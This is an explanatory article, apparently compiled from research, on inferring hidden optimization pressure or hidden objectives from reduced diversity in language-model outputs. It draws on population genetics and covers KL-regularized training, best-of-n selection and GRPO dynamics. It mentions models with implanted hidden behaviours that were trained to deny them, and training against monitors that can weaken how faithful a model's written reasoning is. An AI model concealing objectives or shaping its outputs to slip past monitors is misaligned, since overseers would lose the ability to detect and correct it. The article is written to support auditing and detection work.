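# Detecting hidden optimization in language model outputs from loss of diversity

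## What is being detected, and the genetics it borrows from

Language models often give answers that are far more alike than the question requires. To detect hidden optimization from this loss of diversity, an examiner studies the statistics of a model's outputs to try to infer whether some process made certain outputs common because they scored well on a criterion. Any such process is *optimization pressure*, and a criterion that shaped the outputs without the examiner's knowledge is a *hidden objective*. Population geneticists have faced a problem of the same form for decades. Unusually little variety around a gene can mean that natural selection favoured one version of it, or only that the population once shrank to a few members. The methods geneticists use to tell these causes apart are the obvious ones to try on text.

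Suppose an examiner asks one model 1,000 times to name a tree and gets "oak" 950 times, which is a realistic figure. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, eight times each, and 95% of the answers were "oak". When asked only to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. The examiner wants to know whether something selected "oak". A rater may have preferred it during training, or the model may only be exaggerating a human habit. In an older survey, 31% of the American undergraduates also named oak first.

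Similar outputs need explaining only when many different answers would be acceptable. A model that answers "Paris" 1,000 times when asked for the capital of France is working properly. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) treats variety as a fault in factual answers and a merit in creative ones. Detecting a loss of variety also requires a large sample. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) found that 1.1 million poems from 16 models heavily reused a small set of words, opening phrases and rhymes, which someone reading only one or two of the poems could easily miss.

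### How a criterion gets into a model

A language model defines a probability distribution over texts. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software draws one token according to these probabilities, which is called *sampling*, then adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. The examiner's 1,000 answers are draws from a distribution that the examiner never sees directly.

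Training changes the distribution. *Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a chosen set of examples and makes similar texts more probable. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates outputs, something scores them, and an update raises the probability of those that scored well. Pressure can also act without training. An operator who draws ten answers and publishes the best-scoring one shifts what the public sees without changing the model.

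One possible source of hidden optimization is a *grader*, the program, model or person whose score decides which outputs training reinforces or an operator keeps. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a case. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same task without them. Nerdy responses were 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", roughly 78 times as many per response as other responses. As use of the words rose in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, it rose in nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

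A *monitor* is a system that reads a model's outputs or written reasoning to flag unwanted behaviour. If a flag lowers the model's reward, training favours wording that the monitor doesn't flag. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar and Bakker, 2026) lists optimization against a monitor among the pressures that can weaken the link between a model's written reasoning and what it actually does. This optimization might show up in the text as missing words.

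The remaining possible cause is the hidden objective, which may have acted through a grader or the choice of training examples. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for practice in finding hidden objectives. Each model has one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and further training made the models less likely to admit to it.

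### Selection, drift and demography

Six terms carry most of the borrowed argument.

| Term | Example in genetics | Proposed counterpart in model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | At one position in the genome, some people carry the letter A and others G | "Oak" or "maple" as the answer to one prompt |
| Frequency | G makes up 55% of the copies on an island | "Oak" makes up 55% of the answers |
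| Selection | A version of an immune gene helps its carriers survive infection and becomes more common | A grader scores "oak" higher, and training makes it more common |
| Drift | G rises from 55% to 60% through the luck of which children inherit it | A new model learns from a finite batch of an old model's answers in which "oak" happened to come up often |
| Demography | Every living black-footed ferret in a rebuilt population descends from seven animals | The fine-tuning data come from a handful of authors |
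| Null model | The diversity that drift and mutation alone would produce | The spread of answers if no criterion had favoured any of them |

The island is Pitcairn in the South Pacific, which 29 people settled in 1790. *Genetic Drift* (2023), a chapter by the geneticist Jonathan Pritchard, uses it as a thought experiment. The ferrets come from LibreTexts' *Genetic Drift and Neutral Diversity*. Disease and habitat loss had reduced the species to 18 wild animals when keepers took them into captivity, and only seven bred. The population has since recovered to more than 300, but its genetic diversity has stayed low. This could have happened even if the seven that bred had no better genes than the others.

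*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) applies the genetic vocabulary to generated text. Drift is the loss of rare forms when models learn from finite batches of earlier output, with no preference for any content. Selection occurs when ranking, checking or publication filters what later models learn from. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) draws the same analogy and extends it, for example by comparing fresh human text to immigrants.

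The analogy needs inheritance. Drawing 1,000 answers from a fixed model leaves that model unchanged, and the differences between one batch and the next are ordinary sampling error. They become drift when another model learns from the batch. The arithmetic of a single step is the same in both situations. Let a variant have frequency *p*, make *M* independent draws, and call its frequency among the draws *p′*. Then

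E[*p′*] = *p* and Var(*p′*) = *p*(1 − *p*)/*M*.

The expected frequency stays the same, but the uncertainty around it grows, and it grows faster when *M* is small. (For a population of *N* people, *M* is 2*N*, because everyone carries two copies of most genes.) With *p* = 0.55 and 100 draws, the new frequency falls between about 45% and 65% in 95 cases out of 100. With 1,000 draws, the range narrows to about 52% to 58%.

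Selection changes the expected frequency itself. If a filter is twice as likely to keep an "oak" as any other answer, the expected frequency of "oak" rises from *p* to 2*p*/(1 + *p*), or from 55% to 71%. That is well outside the drift range of 52% to 58%. But an examiner who has only the outputs can't detect the change, because they don't know the starting frequency was 55%.

Drift also lowers diversity, which may seem odd for a process with no direction. Take two variants and let *H* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) be the chance that two random draws differ. Because E[*p′*²] equals *p*² plus the variance, the expected value of *H* after one round is

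2(*p* − *p*² − *p*(1 − *p*)/*M*) = *H*(1 − 1/*M*).

Each round therefore removes, on average, a fraction 1/*M* of the diversity, which is a thousandth when *M* is 1,000 and a fourteenth for seven breeding ferrets. Rare variants tend to be lost first. A word of frequency *p* is absent from all *M* draws with probability (1 − *p*)^*M*, so a word that accounts for one token in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a batch of 1,000 tokens. If the next model learns only from that batch and gives unseen words no probability, the word is permanently lost.

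These formulas describe simple models very well. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) trained generations of a small model that predicts each word from the two before it. The drift formula, with no adjustable parameters, predicted the surviving share of rare words to within 0.028 at every generation. Neural networks deviate from the formulas. A pretrained network in the same experiments lost more than drift predicts at the first copy and less afterwards. Gilestro found that small sequence networks lost variety more slowly than drift predicts, while an image network lost it faster. Loss beyond what the formula predicts can therefore come from the way a network learns, even when no grader is involved.

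The null model is therefore important. Its precursor in genetics is Motoo Kimura's neutral theory, which holds that most molecular change comes from drift rather than advantage. Pritchard explains in *Natural Selection III* (2023) that geneticists use the theory as a null hypothesis even though much of the interesting biology lies in the exceptions. OpenAI reasoned similarly about the word "goblin". A general internet fashion would have spread the word fairly evenly across personalities, but two thirds of the mentions came from one.

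Rejecting a null model rules out only the explanation built into that model. Parikh tested whether models choose answers simply in proportion to how common the words are. Sampling from the observed answers this way would have given the top answer a 12% share on average, but its actual share was 63%. Word frequency therefore does not explain the concentration, but this does not show that a grader does, because three families of open models already favoured many of the same answers before any fine-tuning.

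### Measuring diversity

Take four answers to a request for a metaphor about time: "time is a river", "time is a river", "time is a thief" and "time is a weaver". The usual measures give these results.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −(½ log₂ ½ + ¼ log₂ ¼ + ¼ log₂ ¼) | 1.5 bits |
| Chance that two outputs match | (½)² + (¼)² + (¼)² | 0.375 |
| Average pairwise distance | Of six pairs, one is identical and five differ in one word out of four: (5 × ¼)/6 | 0.21 |
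| Share of distinct three-word sequences | Four different sequences out of eight | 0.50 |

Entropy is zero when every answer is the same and rises as the answers spread out evenly. Raising 2 to the entropy gives the effective number of answers. Here it is about 2.8, so the sample is as varied as one with 2.8 equally common answers. Researchers call entropy *policy entropy* when they compute it from a model's own probabilities instead of from a sample.

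The chance of a match is the sum of the squared frequencies, and geneticists call one minus that sum heterozygosity. The 0.375 includes the chance of drawing the same one of the four answers twice. If that is ruled out, only one of the six possible pairs matches, so the chance is 0.17. The difference matters with four answers but hardly at all with 1,000.

Pairwise distance measures how much two answers differ, much as a geneticist counts the positions at which two stretches of DNA differ. For longer texts, researchers usually convert each answer into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and compare those. The share of distinct word sequences is the easiest measure to compute but also the easiest to misuse. It tends to fall as a sample grows because common phrases recur, so the samples being compared need to be the same size. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* counts distinct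 three-word sequences per 1,000 words of output.

A measure can also change with how the examiner defines a variant. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, and the river appeared in 80.5% of them. The effective number of images was still 6.23, largely because some models offered several metaphors to choose from. Among responses that settled on one, it fell to 1.86. In a pilot by Parikh, one model scored as unusually original on an embedding measure only because it was wordy and formatted its answers differently.

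### What the examiner can see, and how the examiner can be wrong

An examiner with *outputs only* sees the combined effect of the model, its settings and the service running it. Temperature and extended reasoning can each narrow a sample of answers even if no one rewarded those answers. Parikh requested temperature 0 from all 105 models, but the spread of answers did not change for 47 of them, so the service had evidently not applied the setting. Of the 25 models that let the user switch off extended reasoning, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

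An examiner with *outputs plus a reference model*, meaning the model as it was before the optimization under study, has the missing starting frequency. Even comparing related models helps. Two DeepSeek releases built on the same pretrained base gave different top answers in 40 of Parikh's 96 categories, which suggests that later training caused the differences. The newer release gave more varied answers.

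*Training checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training, show when a change appeared. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, never produced "serendipity" in 199 valid answers to "Pick a word". The word's share rose to 14% after fine-tuning on example answers, then fell to 7% after training on preferences and 2% after training on rewards. Someone who compared only the first and last versions might have concluded that training on rewards made the word more common, although that stage reduced its share.

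Access to *model internals* lets the examiner read exact probabilities and study the computation behind them, but it helps less than one might expect. When Sheshadri and colleagues set an AI agent to find the implanted behaviours, it identified the right one in 35.5% of runs through ordinary conversation. With the best tool, which collected the model's continuations of many varied raw texts, it succeeded in 58.0% of runs. Every tool that used the model's internals did worse than this.

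Even in that best result, the agent missed the behaviour in 42% of runs. Each miss is a *false negative*, meaning that the pressure was real but the examiner did not find it. The agent could choose its own prompts and read the replies for meaning, so an examiner who has only diversity statistics should expect to miss more. Some selection does not reduce diversity. Human immune genes known as the MHC are extremely varied because natural selection favours people who carry different versions, and a grader that rewards novelty could have a similar effect on text.

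A *false positive* is the reverse error, reporting optimization where there was none. A test with a 5% false positive rate would flag about five of Parikh's 96 prompts by chance. A badly chosen comparison causes more false positives than chance does. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued from embeddings that models repeat themselves and one another, and treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Answers to unrelated prompts score only about 0.11. But when Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20% to 32% of the pairs also exceeded 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

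Parikh ran into both errors in a search for pairs of models that share rare answers. A first test flagged 259 of 5,460 pairs. But some models generally avoid the most common answer, and two such models will share rare answers even if they are unrelated. Models also differ in how far down the list of answers they go. Once the test accounted for both tendencies, it flagged no pairs. This result is also weak evidence, because any two models share few rare answers in 96 categories. When Parikh pooled the pairs by family, related models shared more rare answers than these tendencies would predict.

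The examiner with 950 oaks is in the same position. Drift, a narrow set of training sources, the wording of the prompt and the settings of the service can all make answers alike, and the examiner has to test each of these explanations before attributing the similarity to a grader, a monitor or a hidden objective. The question is then whether the statistics of the outputs, with or without a reference model for comparison, can show that optimization took place.

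## What optimization against a score does to a model's outputs

Training a model to score well often makes its outputs more repetitive, but the usual training objective can also increase diversity or leave it unchanged. The effect depends on how common high-scoring outputs were before training and how strongly training favors them, and both influences can be calculated in simple cases.

### How a reward changes each output's probability

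Take a single prompt. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the reference model gives the output *y*, let *r*(*y*) be the grader's score, and let *q*(*y*) be the probability after training. Maximizing the score alone would put all the probability on the top-scoring output. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for leaving the reference model, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(*q*‖*p*) = Σ *q*(*y*) log[*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)].

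This is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the factor by which each output's probability changed. It is zero when the two models agree. Training then looks for the *q* that maximizes

Σ *q*(*y*)*r*(*y*) − *β* KL(*q*‖*p*),

where *β* is the price of change. A large *β* keeps the model close to where it started.

The solution has a simple form. Multiply each old probability by exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*), then divide by the total *Z* so that the results sum to one:

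*t*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*)/*Z*.

Solving the formula for the score gives *r*(*y*) = *β* log[*t*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)] + *β* log *Z*. Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms in *p* and leaves *β* log *Z* − *β* KL(*q*‖*t*). Only the second term depends on *q*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so *q* = *t* maximizes the objective. Statisticians call reweighting *p* by exp(*r*/*β*) *exponential tilting*. The filter that was twice as likely to keep an "oak" did the same thing, with a factor of 2 in place of exp(*r*/*β*).

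Suppose the reference model gives four answers with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the grader gives one point to one of them and zero to the rest. If *β* is 1 and the point goes to the most likely answer, its weight rises from 0.4 to 0.4 × 2.718 = 1.087. The four weights now sum to 1.687, so the answer's new probability is 1.087 / 1.687 = 0.64. The table shows this case and three others. Entropy is in nats, which use natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits).

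| Rewarded answer | *β* | New probabilities | Entropy | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.28 | 3.6 |
| Commonest | 1 | 0.64, 0.18, 0.12, 0.06 | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| Rarest | 1 | 0.34, 0.26, 0.17, 0.23 | 1.36 | 3.9 |
| Rarest | 0.5 | 0.24, 0.18, 0.12, 0.45 | 1.27 | 3.6 |
| Rarest | 0.2 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0.94 | 0.28 | 1.3 |

Rewarding the most common answer lowers entropy, and giving the same reward to the rarest answer raises it. In the fourth row, the rarest answer's share more than quadruples but entropy barely changes, so an examiner who compared only the two models' entropies would miss a large change.

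### Why weak penalties leave one answer

In the last row the penalty is weak and one answer takes nearly everything. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this kind of collapse is often the correct solution of the objective and no failure of the training algorithm. Their argument rests on the ratio between two outputs *a* and *b*, in which *Z* cancels:

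*t*(*a*)/*t*(*b*) = [*p*(*a*)/*p*(*b*)] × exp([*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)]/*β*).

The ratio of two outputs' probabilities depends exponentially on the difference in their scores. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low *β*, and at that setting a score difference of just 0.01 multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An output can therefore dominate a sample even though it scored only slightly higher than the others, and an examiner who doesn't know *β* can infer little about the size of the score difference from how concentrated the sample is.

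When two outputs score the same, the exponential equals one, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. Equal scores are common in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), where a program checks the final answer and gives every correct one the same reward. If the reference model used one correct method four times as often as another, the optimum keeps that ratio at every value of *β*. Lowering the penalty makes wrong answers less likely but does not increase the share of correct answers that use the rarer method.

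*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same tilted formula as GX-Chen and colleagues but concludes that a KL penalty *prevents* collapse, because every output that the reference model could produce keeps a probability above zero. The two papers differ in what they count as collapse. With a *β* of 0.001 and a one-point reward for the rarest answer, the other three answers would together have a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is above zero but too small for any of them to ever appear in a sample. An examiner works from samples, so GX-Chen and colleagues' definition is the relevant one here.

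### Keeping the best of several outputs

In *best-of-n* selection, an operator publishes only the top-scoring of *n* outputs. Assume that no two outputs tie, and for each output let *u* be the probability that a random draw from the reference model scores lower. For the best of *n* draws, *u* is below *x* only if it is below *x* for all *n* draws, which has probability *xⁿ*, so the density of *u* is *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. Since *u* is uniform between 0 and 1 for an ordinary draw, this density is the factor by which selection multiplies an output's probability. The factor is *n* for the best possible output and close to zero for poor ones.

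The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor, log *n* + (*n* − 1) E[log *u*]. Under the density just given, E[log *u*] is −1/*n*, so the divergence is

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Ties can only reduce the KL divergence, so the formula gives an upper bound for real outputs. The bound is 1.40 nats for *n* = 10 and only 3.62 for *n* = 100. Best-of-*n* also can't make any output more than *n* times as common as before, a limit that tilting doesn't have.

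In the four-answer example, best-of-10 returns the rarest answer whenever it appears among the ten draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The divergence is 0.89 nats, well under the bound, because the score has only two values and most draws tie. The entropy falls to 1.02. Tilting with a *β* of about 0.35 would produce the same distribution. Some *β* will match best-of-n in this way for any right-or-wrong score with ties broken at random, because both procedures preserve the relative probabilities of answers with the same score. An examiner therefore could not tell a trained model from a filtered one using only the answers to one prompt.

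In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measure optimization pressure from both training and best-of-*n* by the divergence *K* from the reference model. In their mathematical model, where true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, a divergence of *K* can raise average quality by at most *σ*√(2*K*), so doubling the maximum gain takes four times the divergence. For best-of-ten, the limit is 1.67*σ*. The best of ten independent normal values averages 1.54*σ* above the mean, which is close to that limit.

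*K* also limits detection. If an examiner knew both distributions exactly, each output would provide *K* nats of evidence on average. At 1.40 nats, a typical output would favour the true explanation by a factor of about 4, and ten independent outputs would favour it by more than a million, so the pressure in best-of-10 would be easy to detect. Without the reference distribution, or with only a single measure of diversity, the examiner loses much of that evidence.

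### When entropy falls and when it rises

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a rule that explains the table. Define an output's *advantage* as its score minus the model's current average score. If the pressure increases slightly, each probability *q*(*y*) changes in proportion to *q*(*y*) times its advantage. Entropy is −Σ *q* log *q*, and since the changes in *q* sum to zero, its rate of change reduces to

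−Cov(log *q*, advantage).

Entropy falls if likely outputs score above average and rises if unlikely ones do. In the example, rewarding the most common answer gives a covariance of 0.145, so entropy starts to fall at that rate per unit of *r*/*β*. Rewarding the rarest answer gives a covariance of −0.102, so entropy starts to rise.

When only one answer earns a reward, the covariance is zero if that answer's probability equals one divided by the effective number of answers, which is 1/3.6, or 0.28, at the start. Rewarding the answer with probability 0.3 therefore lowers entropy slightly, while rewarding the one with probability 0.2 raises it. For the same reason, rewarding the rarest answer raises entropy at first but lowers it once that answer's probability passes about 0.26, because by then it is one of the likely answers.

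In practice the covariance is mostly positive, presumably because an already fairly good model tends to give its best answers most often. Cui and colleagues trained eleven open models from four families with no KL penalty. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, policy entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual improvement. Performance *R* and entropy *H* followed the curve *R* = −*a*e*ᴴ* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are fitted constants, so performance reaches its ceiling of *b* − *a* when entropy is zero.

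Lost entropy may not be a reliable gauge of optimization, though that curve suggests it could be, because a later training method improved a model more while reducing its entropy less. Cui and colleagues themselves developed the method, KL-Cov, which holds back updates to the tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), their summary in the documentation of a training library, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as ordinary training did at its plateau. A 32-billion-parameter model also had a higher average score with KL-Cov, at 52.2 against 45.8 with ordinary training.

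*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods and found that their ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. One method drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet the 7-billion-parameter model it trained still solved 71.0% of a set of mathematics problems, against 77.2% for the best method. In another run, which used a technique designed to preserve entropy, accuracy dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 updates as the model's answers ran on to the length limit.

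The covariance rule is exact only for idealized updates. Cui and colleagues reported a precise match with their measurements, but *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between the covariance and the actual change in entropy. It suggests this is because the derivation assumes a simpler optimizer than the one developers use. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proves a more general version, in which the covariance is with the actual rate of change of each log probability, whatever caused it. It also describes how entropy can rise. If good and bad outputs are similar enough inside the network, penalizing the bad ones can make every sampled output less likely, including the good ones, and the lost probability goes to outputs that the model did not sample.

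### How one correct answer displaces the others

A KL-penalized optimum preserves the ratios between the probabilities of equally correct answers. But many developers use no penalty, and few train all the way to an optimum. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) analyzes what happens during training with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for RLVR. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers and the grader scores each one 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

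Rad and colleagues sort the possible answers to a prompt into a few recurring methods of solution. On average, the probability *pᵢ* of each method follows a version of the *replicator equation*, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

rate of change of *pᵢ* = *pᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̄*).

Here *fᵢ* is the fitness of method *i*, and *f̄* is the average fitness. A method spreads if it does better than average.

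Graders make mistakes, and the model includes them through one number. *J* is the share of correct answers that the grader passes minus the share of wrong answers that it passes. A perfect grader has *J* = 1. One that passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has *J* = 0.7, and one that flips a coin has *J* = 0. Correct answers earn *J* more marks than wrong ones on average, so after the division their lead is *J*/*σ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the marks. In the simplest case, with one correct method and one wrong one, the probability *w* of a wrong answer changes at the rate

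−*η*(*J*/*σ*)*w*²(1 − *w*)²,

where *η* is the learning rate. If *J* is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is negative, they take over. The change is slow when *w* is close to 0 or 1, so the prompts that a model gets right about half the time move fastest.

At *J* = 0, no answer has a systematic advantage, just as a neutral gene has none. The grader still scores answers and the model still updates on the scores, but any change in the answers' frequencies comes from chance or from the training algorithm itself. Experiments with random rewards have since explored the algorithm's effect.

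Now suppose that several methods are correct. Let *sᵢ* be method *i*'s share of the correct answers. When *J* is positive, that share changes in proportion to

*sᵢ*(*sᵢ* − Σ *sⱼ*²).

A correct method's share grows when it is larger than the sum of the squared shares, which is the chance that two random correct answers use the same method. With shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum is 0.30, so the largest share grows, the second is briefly unchanged, and the other two shrink. The sum rises as the largest share grows, and soon the second share is shrinking too. Eventually only the method that started with the largest share survives, although it never scored higher than the others. Among wrong answers the effect is reversed, so they become more evenly spread as they disappear. The shares keep changing only while some answers are wrong, because the algorithm has nothing to reinforce in a group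 where every answer earns the same mark.

The most likely output comes to dominate because the model samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for plain reward maximization. The strength of reinforcement for each outcome is its probability times its advantage. If two correct answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 and everything else is wrong, each has an advantage of 0.5, but the first is reinforced with strength 0.20 and the second with 0.05, so the initial four-to-one ratio between their probabilities keeps growing.

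Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they call this collapse inevitable regardless of KL penalties, because adding a penalty changes the objective to which their theorem applies. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, building the penalty into each step restores the plain replicator equation, under which equally fit methods keep their ratios. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, tested GRPO on a toy problem with 100 possible actions and two equally rewarded regions. GRPO kept both regions with any KL penalty above zero. The theorem also assumes that training can adjust each outcome separately, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them.

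The training algorithm can affect diversity as much as the reward does. Nicolicioiu and colleagues also studied *self-distillation*, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has been shown a correct answer. The copy gives higher probability to answers that resemble the one it saw, which is most likely to use a common method. On the toy problem, self-distillation collapsed to one region at every penalty strength. On a task of finding paths through graphs, a small model trained this way explored fewer kinds of route than one trained with GRPO, although both learned from correct paths. An examiner therefore can't infer the grader's preferences from how much diversity was lost, because an answer may dominate only because it was already more common before training.

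Chance also affects training because each update relies on a group of *G* sampled answers. The drift formula therefore applies with *G* in place of *M*, and Rad and colleagues add a matching noise term to their equation. If a method has probability 0.5, its share of a group of eight answers typically differs from 0.5 by 18 percentage points. The learning rate reduces the effect of each deviation, but when two correct methods start with almost equal probability, chance could still decide which one the model settles on, and a second run with the same grader might produce the other.

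### What the experiments confirm

Rad and colleagues tested the role of *J* by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems. They used groups of eight answers and no KL penalty, and randomly flipped some of the grader's verdicts. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt. The results below are averages over five runs after 1,410 updates.

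| *J* | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

As predicted, the sign of *J* determined the direction. The size of the collapse at −0.1 may be partly due to the software, which gave zero to answers that exceeded the length limit.

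The two graders with *J* = 0.3 are equally good at telling right from wrong, but they can exert different pressure because their marks differ in standard deviation, *σ*. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the strict grader passes about 4% of answers and the lenient one about 74%. The strict grader's marks vary less, and dividing by the smaller *σ* makes each correct answer's lead about 2.3 times as large. The experiment measured only accuracy. It did not check whether one correct method displaced the rest or whether wrong answers became more varied, the predictions most useful for examining diversity.

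In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with GRPO and measured entropy, or how evenly the model spread its probability over the first token of each answer. Entropy fell steadily during training. After one pass through data split by reward, it was 1.52 for the high-reward group and 2.44 for the low-reward group. Tomihari concludes that growing confidence on high-reward samples drives most of the overall fall. If so, the loss of diversity would help an examiner identify what the grader rewarded. But these are final levels, with no starting level for either group. If the high-reward samples had lower entropy from the start, some or all of the gap existed before training.

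A reinforced word might spread because, according to the same paper, the network's numerical representations of different texts tend to point in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity is 0.61 in Pythia, where 1 would mean identical directions. Part of each update that reinforces a sampled token therefore makes that token more likely in unrelated contexts too. This could help explain how "goblin" spread from OpenAI's Nerdy personality to samples generated without that personality.

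### Optimization that keeps or adds variety

A developer who wants varied outputs can make variety part of the score. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Darling. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and a classifier identifies which of them mean the same thing. Darling then multiplies each response's quality score by the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning, so a response scores lower when others repeat its meaning.

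Li and colleagues trained two Llama models with ordinary GRPO and with Darling. The table gives the number of distinct answers on a novelty test, the share of distinct four-word sequences, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests response quality.

| Model | Distinct answers | Distinct four-word sequences | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before | 5.28 | 93.9% | 31.9% |
| After GRPO | 2.08 | 92.8% | 48.7% |
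| After Darling | 5.49 | 96.0% | 55.2% |
| Llama 70B, before | 2.95 | 91.7% | 44.6% |
| After GRPO | 2.31 | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| After Darling | 4.26 | 95.3% | 80.4% |

Darling improved quality more than GRPO did and left both models with more distinct answers than they had at the start. An examiner looking for a loss of diversity would find none, even though the optimization was strong. When asked four times for one place to buy a leather wallet, the larger model originally answered "Amazon" every time. After training with Darling, it answered "Bellroy" twice, "Fossil" once and "Coach" once.

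The change in diversity shown in the table also depends heavily on how diversity is measured. In the smaller model, GRPO removed more than half of the distinct answers but hardly changed the share of distinct word sequences. In the larger model, the two measures moved in opposite directions. A model can phrase the same suggestion in many ways, which increases the number of distinct word sequences without adding a distinct answer.

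Rewarding a model for diversity can also leave a pattern in its outputs, which depends on how diversity is measured. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) asked models to recommend a city to visit and drew 100 answers from each. The model trained on quality alone mostly repeated one city. A model also rewarded for the average distance between its answers' embeddings settled on two main cities, because two distant clusters are enough to make the average large. An examiner who measured only average distance might have mistaken this model's answers for varied ones. Chen and colleagues' preferred reward uses the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the answers, which measures the volume that their embeddings span. Near-duplicates add almost no volume, and the model trained with this reward recommended the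 widest range of cities.

Other methods offset the advantage of answers that start out more likely. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group, so that a common answer no longer gains from being common. In theory, an outcome's final probability is then proportional to its reward. GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good outputs that the reference model rarely produced. Under their ratio formula, the rarer of two good answers needs an extra *β* log[*p*(*a*)/*p*(*b*)] to end up as likely as the other, where *a* is the more common answer and *b* the rarer. If the starting probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1 and *β* is 1, the bonus is 1.39 points. Such a bonus makes the final distribution more even than the original, so the optimization shows up as a *gain* in diversity.

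Training can increase useful variety even when it doesn't reward diversity. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and drew 32 programs for each. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and treated two programs as the same if their outputs always matched. Models tuned on human or automated preferences produced a larger number of distinct valid programs than models fine-tuned only on examples. Among the valid programs alone, however, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more.

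Both findings hold because preference tuning made far more of the programs work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8 of one model's 32 programs run and 7 of those are distinct, while 28 of another's 32 run and 14 of those are distinct. The second model produces twice as many distinct working programs, but half of its working programs are repeats. Preference tuning also made the code more uniform in wording and structure, though it made the wording of creative writing more varied. An examiner could therefore report that the same kind of training raised or lowered diversity, depending on whether the sample included broken programs and whether the examiner compared what the programs did or how they were written.

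## How diversity falls without selection for any output

A model's outputs can also become more alike when nothing has favoured one answer over another. The training algorithm alone can cause this, as can chance, a narrow set of training examples, or the settings and prompt used to run the model. Before attributing lost diversity to a grader, an examiner needs to know how large each of these effects can be.

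### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Researchers can isolate the effect of a training algorithm by assigning rewards at random. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model built for mathematics, and rewarded each answer by the toss of a fair coin. This is the neutral case, *J* = 0. Policy entropy still fell steadily with *clipping*, a standard safeguard, and rose without it.

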